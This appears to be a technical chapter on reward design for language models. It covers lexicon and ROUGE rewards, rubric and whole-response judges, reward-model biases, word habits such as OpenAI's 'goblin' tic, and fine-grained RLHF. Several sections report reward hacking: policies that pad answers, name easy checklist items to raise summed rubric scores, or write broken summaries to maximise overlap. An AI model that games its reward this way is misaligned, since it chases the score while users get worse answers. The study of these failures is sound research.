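The reference model also keeps most uses of "great" in their usual sense. Suppose it uses the word for praise 95% of the time and for quantity 5% of the time. The reward for "great" multiplies both uses by 3.46, so their proportions don't change and most of the added uses are still praise. Other words in the sentence can change the proportions, since praise often comes with more positive words and "a great many" often comes with mentions of losses.

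Fluent output is therefore weak evidence that the reward accounts for context, because the grammar and most of the good sense come from the reference model. The reference model's protection against repetition also depends on β. At β = 0.1, each "great" would multiply the odds by about 490 instead of 3.46, and repetition would need only 0.2% of the probability of ordinary text.

Marks and colleagues measured average rewards far below the clip: 2.07 for Pythia-70m, 1.95 for Pythia-160m and 1.43 for GPT-Neo-125m, over 1,000 continuations of 30-token openings. These averages correspond to 7 to 10 lexicon points, or two to three uses of "great". Some of those points may come from the openings, since the reward formula includes them. The averages rule out widespread repetition on the scale of sixteen "greats", but they don't measure whether the words were used in the intended sense.

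### What the probes found

Marks and colleagues wanted to recover the word values from a trained model's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another. They chose the five layers that had changed most during training. To make the activations easier to interpret, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features.

They then took IMDb reviews containing lexicon words and made three versions of each, with a positive, a neutral and a negative word in the same place. For example, "That movie was great" would become "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They measured how positively the model represented "great" by the distance between its activations for "great" and "okay". For "awful", they used the distance from "okay" with a minus sign. They then trained a linear regression probe to predict these signed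 distances from the activations, and compared its predictions with the lexicon.

The main measure was Kendall's tau, which is the probability that the two rankings put a random pair of words in the same order minus the probability that they put the pair in opposite orders. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated rankings.

| Model | Kendall's tau | p-value | Positive words with correct sign | Negative words with correct sign |
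|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76.4% | 84.2% |
| Untrained probe | −0.037 | 0.55 | – | – |

Only the correlation for Pythia-160m is statistically significant. Marks and colleagues call it strongly significant, but it is small. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.093 means the probe ordered about 55% of word pairs correctly. Among negative words alone, no model had a significant correlation at the usual 5% level, though two came close, with p-values of 0.078 and 0.081.

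The sign results look much better than the tau results, and the two are hard to reconcile. If half the words were positive and half negative, Pythia-160m's sign accuracy would produce a tau of about 0.25 or more, even if the order within each group were random. One possible explanation is that most of the tested words had the same sign, which would leave few positive–negative pairs. The researchers do describe their training data as highly imbalanced.

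The sign accuracy is also weaker evidence of learning than it seems. The researchers used the lexicon to decide which distances to make negative, so the probe learned the difference between positive and negative words from its own labels. A similar probe might do equally well on a language model that had never received the reward, because pretraining already teaches the model how such words are used. The untrained probe in the table had random weights, so it does not test this possibility. The right comparison would be a probe trained on the original model.

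For GPT-Neo-125m, the probe predicted −0.81 for "precious", whose lexicon score is 2.7. This was the only sign error among eleven randomly chosen words, and Marks and colleagues use it to illustrate how a model's learned feedback might diverge from its training signal.

Ordinary probe error is enough to explain the mistake, and the evidence does not support attributing it to phrases such as "precious little". GPT-Neo-125m had the weakest correlation of the three models, and its probe gave the wrong sign to nearly a quarter of all positive words. The researchers also found larger errors for words that the trained model rarely produced.

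### How to test word senses

The study did not test whether the models treated different senses of a word differently. That would require putting the same word in different contexts, but the study built its probe data by replacing one sentiment word with another in the same review.

Such a test could use pairs of openings that lead to the same word in two senses. For example, "The acting in this film was" can continue with "great" as praise, and "The earthquake left a" can continue with "great many people homeless". For each opening, the experimenter would choose an unscored alternative with a similar meaning, such as "large number of" for "great many", and measure the log odds between the two wordings before and after training.

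At the optimum, the log-odds should rise by 0.4 times the lexicon value if the rest of the text earns the same reward in both cases. For "great", they should rise by 1.24 whether the word expresses praise or quantity, and for "weak", they should fall by 0.76. If the log-odds for "great" rose only when it expressed praise, the policy would have learned something narrower than the reward.

A reward that ignores context could well change the policy differently in different contexts. Training only adjusts the model on texts that it samples, and in film reviews most of the rewarded uses of "great" are praise. The model may therefore learn to praise films more, which raises the reward without making "a great many" any more common in news about earthquakes. Only a measurement on the trained model can show whether the change depends on context.

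The experiment would need a second model trained with a reward that depends on context. Marks and colleagues trained a suitable one in a side experiment, where they rewarded Pythia-70m with the output of DistilBERT, a small language model they used to classify the sentiment of whole reviews. Comparing the two policies on the same sentence pairs would separate the effect of the word list from the general effects of training on positive reviews. Several training runs per reward would show how much the results vary by chance.

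A further check could use matched pairs like those in Keeman's dataset, where each emotional story has a neutral counterpart with the same characters, setting and approximate length. In one neutral story, for example, the college fund has grown as expected. Similar pairs for word senses would keep length and subject from distorting the comparison. Human ratings of complete continuations could then show whether a higher lexicon score went with a more positive text.

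### Summaries trained on word overlap

Before developers began training summarisers on human preferences, many used a reward based on matching words. ROUGE, a family of measures for automatic summaries, compares a summary with a reference written by a person. It counts shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For single words, the commonly used version is

ROUGE-1 = 2 × matches / (words in the summary + words in the reference)

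ROUGE is built from local matches, but a word's value depends on the reference and the rest of the summary. The word "great" earns nothing if the reference does not contain it. Each word can match only as often as it occurs in the reference, so a second "great" may add nothing. Every match also counts for less in a longer summary because the total length is in the denominator. These features remove the reward for writing "great" sixteen times, but they do not make the measure sensitive to meaning.

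Suppose the reference is "The drug did not reduce deaths". The summary "The drug did reduce deaths" shares five words with it and scores 10/11, or 0.91, despite stating the opposite. "Mortality was unchanged" is correct and scores zero. Counting pairs of adjacent words instead lowers the false summary's score to 0.67, but the correct one still scores zero.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained three models to summarise news articles. One imitated reference summaries, another used reinforcement learning with a ROUGE-L reward, and the third combined the two objectives. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the generated and reference summaries, with gaps allowed. Human raters scored the models' summaries from 1 to 10.

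| Training | ROUGE-1 (out of 100) | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the ROUGE reward had the best overlap score and the least readable summaries, often with short or broken-off sentences near the end. Adding imitation restored readability and served much the same purpose as the KL penalty in the word-list experiment.

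In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) replaced the overlap score with a reward model trained on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written references 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate references, 43% of the time. This gap measures the benefit over imitation and doesn't show how the policy would compare with one trained on a ROUGE reward.

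The same study also compared ROUGE with the reward model by sampling many summaries from one model and keeping the one that each scored highest. Selecting by ROUGE improved quality less than selecting by the reward model, and the improvement stopped sooner. ROUGE matched the raters' preferences on about 57% of pairs of summaries from the imitation-trained models, but only about 50%, or chance level, of pairs from the preference-trained policy.

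## What a judgment of the whole response captures, and the word habits it can still teach

A judge of the whole response can, in principle, consider anything in it. The argument for training on such judgments is that quality depends on how the parts fit together, people can compare texts they could not mark point by point, and omissions and tone are properties of the whole text. These claims are largely right, but they do not guarantee that the judge's score depends on the right things.

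### How the parts fit together

Besides contradictions between sentences, a judge of the whole text can notice good advice that comes too late. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of reward design focused on medical advice, gives an example in which a model's answer to an emergency first mentions calling 911 after 2,165 characters. The instruction is correct, so a judge that saw only that sentence would have no reason to mark it down.

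This is a reason to show the judge the whole text, but it doesn't justify reducing the verdict to one number. A sum of token rewards, each conditioned on the preceding text, can express the same preference, and so can a checklist with an item about where the instruction appears.

A judge given the whole response may also rely on only part of it. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing language models, lists "prefix bias" among the known problems of preference data, meaning that the opening of a response disproportionately influences the verdict.

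### Comparing without itemising

In *Lecture 8*, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Most readers can choose, though few could write a marking scheme that predicts their choice. Judging is also easier than writing, since a person may recognise the better poem without being able to write either.

Pairwise comparisons avoid disagreements about how to use a rating scale. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected expert judgments of aesthetic quality using both ratings and comparisons. When the experts rated items one at a time, some gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time and others as much as 81%. The rankings from their ratings had correlations of 0.71 to 0.87 with the group's consensus, compared with 0.78 to 0.92 for the rankings from their comparisons.

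Agreement can still be low. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments, and any two of them agreed only 56.0% of the time. People also disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. They were more consistent when they had first called one response much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%).

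Agreement is higher on other tasks. *TaP* (2025) reports that people and AI judges agreed on around 80% of response pairs, and on 90.33% in the best case. AI judges in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) agreed with one another on 78% of subjective comparisons, but their Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Labels can still be useful when agreement is low. If every rater independently picks the stronger argument with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 56% then corresponds to p = 0.67, or a lead of about 0.7 points in the Bradley–Terry formula, and enough labels would recover that lead.

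More labels do not correct an error that most raters share, such as mistaking length for quality. Lambert also objects that preferences change over time and with the framing of the question. If so, there may be no stable preference for the labels to measure.

### Surface features and length

An answer can leave out a warning, or be condescending without containing a condescending phrase. A judge of the whole response can penalise both faults but has to notice them first, and they are much harder to see than length and layout. The judges of clinical notes were especially unreliable about omissions.

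Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how strongly such features affect learned judges. They had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. They then compared the choices of four reward models and three general-purpose language models with the majority vote of three people.

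The reward models preferred the list-like version in 89.5% of cases and the longer one in 60.1%. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Some of this disagreement must be noise, because a majority of three people is unreliable when two versions are close in quality. The correlations are better evidence of bias, since having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 on average with a reward model's preference but at −0.12 with people's.

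The reward models' training data may explain part of the difference. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from it. When only one response in a pair was list-like, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A reward model with no other information would fit these choices by scoring the list-like response higher by log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points, whatever the question. Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated version always lost reduced the overall disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%.

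AI judges have their own biases. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence that they favour longer answers, text they can easily predict, and answers in a particular position regardless of content.

### Criteria judged on the whole response

A rubric reward tells the judge what to look for. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, using a reference answer as a guide. A judge reads the complete response and marks each criterion c as met (1) or not met (0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

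R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

One example question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria, the right formula and a dose of about 150 milliequivalents, each with a weight of 1. Three important criteria have weights of 0.7 each, an optional one has 0.3, and one about the risk of overcorrection has 0.9. An answer that meets every criterion except the dose, which is what the question asked for, still scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81.

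Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the same criteria and asked for a single grade from 1 to 10. This version had the strongest results overall. They measured medical performance on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In one comparison, a policy trained on single grades scored 23.9% when the judge had no criteria, 31.7% when it had a reference answer, and 35.9% when it had the criteria. All three rewards were single grades, so the gain came from the information given to the judge, not from adding up points.

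Marking each criterion separately lets a developer see where a response lost points. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a preference between two responses does not reveal which criteria either one met.

### Summed points against one overall grade

HealthBench scores are themselves sums of points, so they can hide the problem in the bicarbonate example. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore used two measures. Coverage is the usual HealthBench score, based on criteria specific to each question. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

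The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO. They kept the wording of the criteria fixed and changed how they converted the judge's verdicts into a reward.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate marks | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of criteria, with credit only if all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
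| One overall grade for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the single grade gave better results on both measures than training on the sum, which raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. Shortening the answers barely helped. The model trained on the sum answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

In a test on the untrained model's answers, naming an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and a harmless paraphrase changed it by about as much. A policy can therefore recover the reward it loses by missing a decision if it mentions easy checklist items.

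The problem with the sum was that its criteria interact, as accuracy and tone did earlier. Lack of context wasn't the cause, since every criterion could depend on the complete response. For example, a reminder to drink water helps little if the answer gets the emergency wrong. Requiring all the criteria in a group to hold captures part of that interaction.

Training on one overall grade also left appropriateness well below its starting point. The untrained model scored higher partly because it gave cautious answers that left out much of what the questions required. All of these scores also came from AI judges. Even so, judges from two model families, given no rubric, preferred the untrained model's medical answers to those of the model trained on the sum.

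The effect depends on the subject. In science, training on the sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points, and training on a single grade recovered at most 3.2 of those points. In creative and other writing, training on the sum raised appropriateness by 16.0 points.

Criteria with equal weights may still have unequal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) examines judges that return a probability for each criterion instead of a yes or no. If meeting one criterion raises its score from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting another raises its own score from 0.4 to 0.6, the first counts four times as much. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a statistical model that treats the pattern of verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality. Their policy's average criterion score was 1.7 points higher than with standard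 GRPO.

### Word preferences in whole-response reward models

A reward model can take the complete response as input and still value a word in much the same way wherever it occurs. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for such preferences by having ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a complete answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary had about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

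The researchers compared the scores with two sentiment lexicons: AFINN-111, which rates words from −5 to 5, and BING, which labels them positive or negative. Positive words scored higher on average, but negative words scored higher when the question asked for the worst thing ever. These models therefore take the prompt into account, whereas a context-free sum, like the lexicon reward in the film-review experiment, would rank the words the same way for any question.

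The link with sentiment is mostly justified, since "love" is a better answer than "massacres" when the question is about the greatest thing. The preference for common words is harder to justify. More frequent words scored significantly higher in eight of the ten models for the greatest thing and in seven for the worst thing. After controlling for sentiment, the effect was significant in five models for the greatest thing and eight for the worst.

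Some names for groups of people also scored very low. On a public website where visitors choose between two things, people or concepts at a time, "Black people" ranked about 200th among more than 7,000 entries, but its average rank across the reward models was 6,591. The voters are not a representative sample, but the gap is very large. Christian and colleagues suggest that identity terms appear disproportionately often in responses that raters rejected as harmful, so reward models learn to penalise the terms themselves.

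One-token answers are an unusual test because no other words can modify the token. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 analysis of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, examined phrases in longer answers. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct statement about the capital of France raised its score, while web addresses in an answer lowered its score.

A reader then searched the training data for "https://". In 940 pairs only the rejected response contained it, and in 199 only the preferred one did. A reward model with no other information would fit these pairs by subtracting log(940/199), or 1.55 points, from the score of any response with a link. That penalty ranks 83% of these pairs correctly, but the rest may include cases where the user needed the link. The model in this analysis was weak, and a better reward model could learn to tell the cases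 apart.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a word habit that spread through several of the company's models. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The words usually appeared in metaphors and seemed harmless at first.

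The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the company found that "goblin" mentions were concentrated in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language and enthusiasm for knowledge. This personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

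That percentage is the share of datasets with a positive difference, and it does not measure how large the difference was. It also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word itself. Answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. A test could separate the two explanations by replacing "goblin" with another playful image in the same answer and scoring both versions.

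Training applied the Nerdy reward only to prompts with the Nerdy instructions. But during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers to prompts without those instructions. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a change learned in one setting can carry over to the other. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning. It found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

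OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it used these words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the words.

### How accompanying words receive credit

OpenAI did not publish how training assigned credit to individual tokens, so nobody outside the company can say whether credit assignment contributed to the habit. It may have done so through an advantage shared by all the tokens in a response, as in RLOO or GRPO.

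Suppose RLOO samples four answers to a question about a software bug. Two are playful and score 1, and two are plain and score 0. One playful answer compares the bug to a goblin and the other to a stubborn mule. Each playful answer has an advantage of 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, so "goblin" receives +0.67 even if the judge cared only about the tone.

As in the Canberra example, this misplaced credit cancels out with enough samples, but a training run has a limited number. If "goblin" happens to appear in several high-scoring answers and "mule" in none, training raises the probability of "goblin", and later samples contain it more often.

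Training can also make the word more common without any error in assigning credit, because it makes playful answers more frequent and playful answers use the word more often. Suppose "goblin" appears in 5% of playful answers and 0.1% of plain ones. Raising the share of playful answers from 10% to 90% then makes the word nearly eight times as common.

If the judge does give extra points for the word "goblin" itself, more precise credit assignment will not help. It would trace the extra points to that word and reinforce it sooner. Fixing the problem then requires changing the reward.

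### Words overused after preference training

"Delve" became the best-known example of a word that language models overuse. The habit has spread to human speech. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts in which the use of "delve" and "meticulous" rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release.

In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini complete 100,000 English news sentences and compared a 12-token stretch of each completion with the original. "Emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's versions and 16 of the human ones. Verbs with similar meanings were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. The comparison shows which words the finished model overuses, but not which stage of training caused the overuse.

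In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tried to identify the training stage that leads to word overuse. They had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 continue the same scientific abstracts. The Instruct version had also gone through instruction tuning and preference training. It used "nuanced" 84 times as often as the base model, and "underscore" 29 times as often. The exact ratio for "nuanced" is unreliable because the base model used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words, but the increase is clear.

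To test whether raters' preferences could be responsible, Juzek and Ward made 30 pairs of abstracts. The abstracts in each pair covered the same topic at similar length, but one used many of these words and the other few. The participants came from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. In 4,039 comparisons, they chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

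A preference this small can still have a noticeable effect. It corresponds to a reward difference of 0.096 in the Bradley–Terry formula. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the wordier style by exp(0.096/0.1), or about 2.6.

The apparent preference could easily be due to chance. A simple test gives a significant result, but it treats all 4,039 choices as independent. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but they tested its average against zero rather than the relevant 50%. The standard error of that average is about 1.6 percentage points, so the lead of 2.4 points is only 1.5 standard errors.

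The experiment also doesn't explain the most extreme word, "nuanced". In pairs where the wordier version contained it, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time. They may have recognised the word as a sign of AI writing, as Juzek and Ward suggest, or the original raters may have had different tastes.

A general preference for familiar text could also contribute. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that raters favour responses to which a base model assigns high probability, even when choosing between equally correct answers. This would fit the reward models' preference for common words, and it could narrow a policy's vocabulary even if raters didn't like any particular word. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved the variety of a model's answers but direct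 preference optimisation reduced it.

Preference training does not always produce the same habits. *Not X, but When* (2026) found that commercial models writing in Mandarin used one rhetorical construction 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.942 in human writing. Ten of twelve open models used it fewer than 0.5 times, although some of the twelve had gone through preference training.

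Word habits also differ between developers' models. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) found "light" in more than 40% of each tested model's poems. But "plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of poems by Google's Gemma 3 models, depending on size, and in no more than 2% of any other model's. This suggests a cause specific to Gemma's data or training rather than a taste that all raters share.

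## Human feedback on sentences and spans

Raters can mark the faulty sentence or phrase in a long answer, which a single verdict on the whole answer does not identify. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) based a training method on such marks and called it Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They tested it on making a model's text less toxic and on answering factual questions at length.

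### The reward equation

The method uses a separate reward model for each kind of error, and each model scores segments of a size that suits that error. It uses three for question answering.

| Error | Segment scored | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Sub-sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
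| Missing information | Whole response | Any number | 0.3 |

Each score goes to the last token of its segment. The reward for token t is

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j [t ends segment j] × w_k × R_k(x, y, j) − β log( π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) )

Here k runs over the reward models, j runs over the segments that model k scores, and w_k is the weight given to model k. The bracket is 1 if token t is the last token of segment j and 0 otherwise. The final term is the KL penalty, applied to each token. An ordinary whole-response reward is the special case with one reward model and one segment.

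In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The policy first answers that boiling takes longer there, which receives 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for the factual error. It then adds that water boils at a lower temperature at altitude, which receives 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for factuality. The full answer scores 0.3 for completeness, bringing the total to 0.9. The false sentence contributes −0.2, but the reward-to-go of its tokens is still 0.9 because it includes all later rewards. Training can identify the error only by comparing that 0.9 with the value expected at the start of the answer.

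The relevance and factuality models take the complete response as input, so a sentence's score can depend on later text. A sentence's reward-to-go therefore excludes any effect it has on the scores of earlier sentences.

### Toxicity: the same reward in different places

In the toxicity experiment, GPT-2 large continued sentences from the web that tend to provoke offensive text, writing at most 48 tokens. The reward came from Perspective, a widely used classifier that gives a text a toxicity score T between 0 and 1. One version of the training used a whole-response reward of 1 − T(complete text). The other gave each sentence the change it brought about:

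T(text before the sentence) − T(text including the sentence)

These changes add up to T(empty text) − T(complete text), which differs from the whole-response reward only by a constant. The two versions therefore rank all responses identically and differ only in where in the response they assign the reward.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
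| Whole-response reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity is the highest score among four continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, GPT-2 XL, and a low value is a rough sign of fluency. Sentence rewards led to lower toxicity and perplexity, and toxicity also fell faster during training. However, sentence rewards required more calls to the classifier.

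If the value network were exact, the placement of the penalty would not change any token's advantage, because the value after a toxic sentence would already be lower by the amount of the coming penalty. The benefit therefore has to come from errors in the value network, which here was a smaller model than the policy.

Suppose the first sentence raises T to 0.6 and a harmless second sentence leaves it there. The whole-response reward is 0.4. A value network that cannot yet recognise toxicity might predict 0.85 everywhere, so with λ = 1 the harmless sentence gets an advantage of 0.4 − 0.85 = −0.45. With sentence rewards, the first sentence receives the penalty and the second receives a reward of zero. If the network predicts −0.05 everywhere, the second sentence's advantage is +0.05. A harmless sentence that comes before a toxic one is not protected in this way, because its reward-to-go still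 includes the later penalty.

The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Wu and colleagues searched the same settings for both versions and chose ones that gave similar perplexity, which were β = 0.3 and λ = 0.99 for the whole-response version and β = 0.1 and λ = 0.95 for the sentence version. At the optimum, lowering T by 0.1 multiplies a response's odds by 1.4 with β = 0.3 and by 2.7 with β = 0.1, so the sentence version's weaker KL penalty probably accounts for some of the difference in toxicity. It is unlikely to account for all of it, because the researchers found that a weaker penalty lowers toxicity but raises perplexity, and the sentence version had lower perplexity as well.

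Perspective supplied both the reward and the test score, so the experiment is good evidence that giving a reward earlier helps a policy optimise it, but weaker evidence about how toxic people would find the outputs.

### What annotators marked, and how far they agreed

Wu and colleagues collected new labels for question answering. They started from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions, and supplied Wikipedia passages with each question. They fine-tuned a T5-large model on 1,000 human-written answers and used it to answer the remaining questions. Annotators marked errors in one answer to each of 2,853 training questions.

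Annotators marked the shortest span that contained each error and gave each span one error type. Relevance took priority, so they did not check the facts in spans already marked as irrelevant or repetitive. Factual errors made up 24% of the marked spans, but because of this rule, that share understates how often the model was wrong. Annotators also wrote a corrected version of each answer.

Two annotators who marked the same 300 answers seldom agreed on the exact boundaries of an error. But they agreed on whether a sub-sentence had a relevance error in 83% of cases, on whether a sentence had a factual error in 92%, and on whether an answer was complete in 85%. Wu and colleagues chose the segment sizes because of this higher agreement. The 85% figure is less impressive than it looks because 75% of answers were incomplete, and two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of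 the time.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with looser instructions. Annotators highlighted whatever they liked or disliked in a response and ticked reasons from a list. They agreed moderately on which of two responses was better (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.47), but their agreement on exact spans was negligible. They may still have agreed about quality, since they weren't asked to mark every fault and two readers can mark different faults that both would accept.

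Marking spans took little extra time in either study, evidently because annotators spend most of their time reading. Wu and colleagues report about six minutes and $1.65 per question, whether annotators marked errors in one answer or compared four answers in pairs. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, choosing between two responses took 419 seconds, and doing that and marking spans in both took 455.

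### Why missing information needs the whole response

An omission, such as the allergy missing from the clinical note, has no span to mark. The annotators instead marked the passage sentences that the answer should have used. Scoring completeness sentence by sentence would penalise the opening of every answer, because an answer is incomplete until it is finished. Rewarding the first mention of each required fact would avoid this, but it requires a list of those facts for every question.

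Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to compare whole answers by how much of the required material they covered. They matched each part of a corrected answer to the passage sentence it drew on, did the same for four sampled answers, and paired answers that covered more of the required material with answers that covered less. The model, trained on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, picked the more complete answer 70.9% of the time. Their ordinary preference model predicted annotators' overall choices only 57.2% of the time.

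They take this gap as a sign that overall judgments are more ambiguous than judgments of a single quality. That may be true, but a matching program produced the completeness pairs by a fixed rule, which is easier to learn than people's choices. The other two models were also far from perfect. The factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, while always answering "no error" would have scored 68% on its training data.

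### Question answering: better answers, unclear cause

Human evaluators compared two policies' answers to 200 test questions. One policy was trained on the three fine-grained rewards and the other on a single preference score. The evaluators judged the fine-grained policy's answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. The fine-grained policy also made fewer factual and relevance errors. Training on the preference score reduced factual errors but increased relevance errors.

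The result for overall quality was much closer. Evaluators preferred the fine-grained policy's answer in 30.5% of cases (61) and the other answer in 24.5% (49), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Fine-grained training also scored highest on the automatic measure. The share of sentences with no detected factual error was 74.9% before training, 78.1% after preference training and 81.6% after fine-grained training. However, the factuality model that detected the errors had also provided the reward for fine-grained training, so this measure favours the policy trained on it.

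The experiment cannot show why the fine-grained policy did better. The two policies differed in their labels, criteria, reward models, KL weights and λ, as well as in where the reward was placed. The experiment lacked a control policy that received the same three sets of scores, added up and placed on the last token.

### Rewards that compete

The weights let a developer choose between kinds of answer. Wu and colleagues kept the weights for facts and completeness fixed and varied the one for relevance.

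| Relevance weight | Sub-sentences judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 98.7 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 109.6 |

Background information from the passages is usually accurate and makes an answer more complete, but the relevance model often penalises it. During training, the relevance reward rose for the first 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness reward fell and then rose.

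The rewards affect response length partly because they score each segment by its level, whereas the toxicity experiment rewarded changes in score. Each sentence judged factual earns 0.5 points, and each sentence judged false loses 0.5. About 75% of sentences passed before training, so an extra sentence of average quality added about 0.25 points. Sub-sentences passed the relevance test only 51% of the time, so an extra one added almost nothing on average. The surest way to raise the factuality total is to copy more of the passages, and only the relevance reward discourages this.

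Removing one reward model at a time confirmed how much the reward models depended on each other. Without the relevance model, the average answer length rose from 102 to 179, and the answers copied heavily from the passages. Removing the factuality model instead reduced the average length to 78, and the policy answered directly but invented many facts.

### The same error labels as spans or as a total

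Translation research comes closer to the missing control, because researchers can train on the same error marks either span by span or combined into one score. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) used xCOMET, a network that predicts error spans and their severity. One policy received a reward for each token based on its span's severity, and another received a single reward, a weighted average of the same severities. Token rewards led to higher scores on COMET-22, an automatic quality measure, in all seven comparisons, by 0.15 to 2.25 points.

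The size of the rewards mattered as much as their placement. In English–French translation, the policy trained with one averaged score reached 86.08. Token rewards reached 87.17 when correct tokens received 8 points and minor, major and critical errors received 4, 2 and 1. With the weights that translation evaluators normally use (0, −1, −5 and −25), token rewards reached only 85.97. When every token receives a positive reward, the total also grows with the length of the translation. An average does not, so the two rewards favour somewhat different translations.

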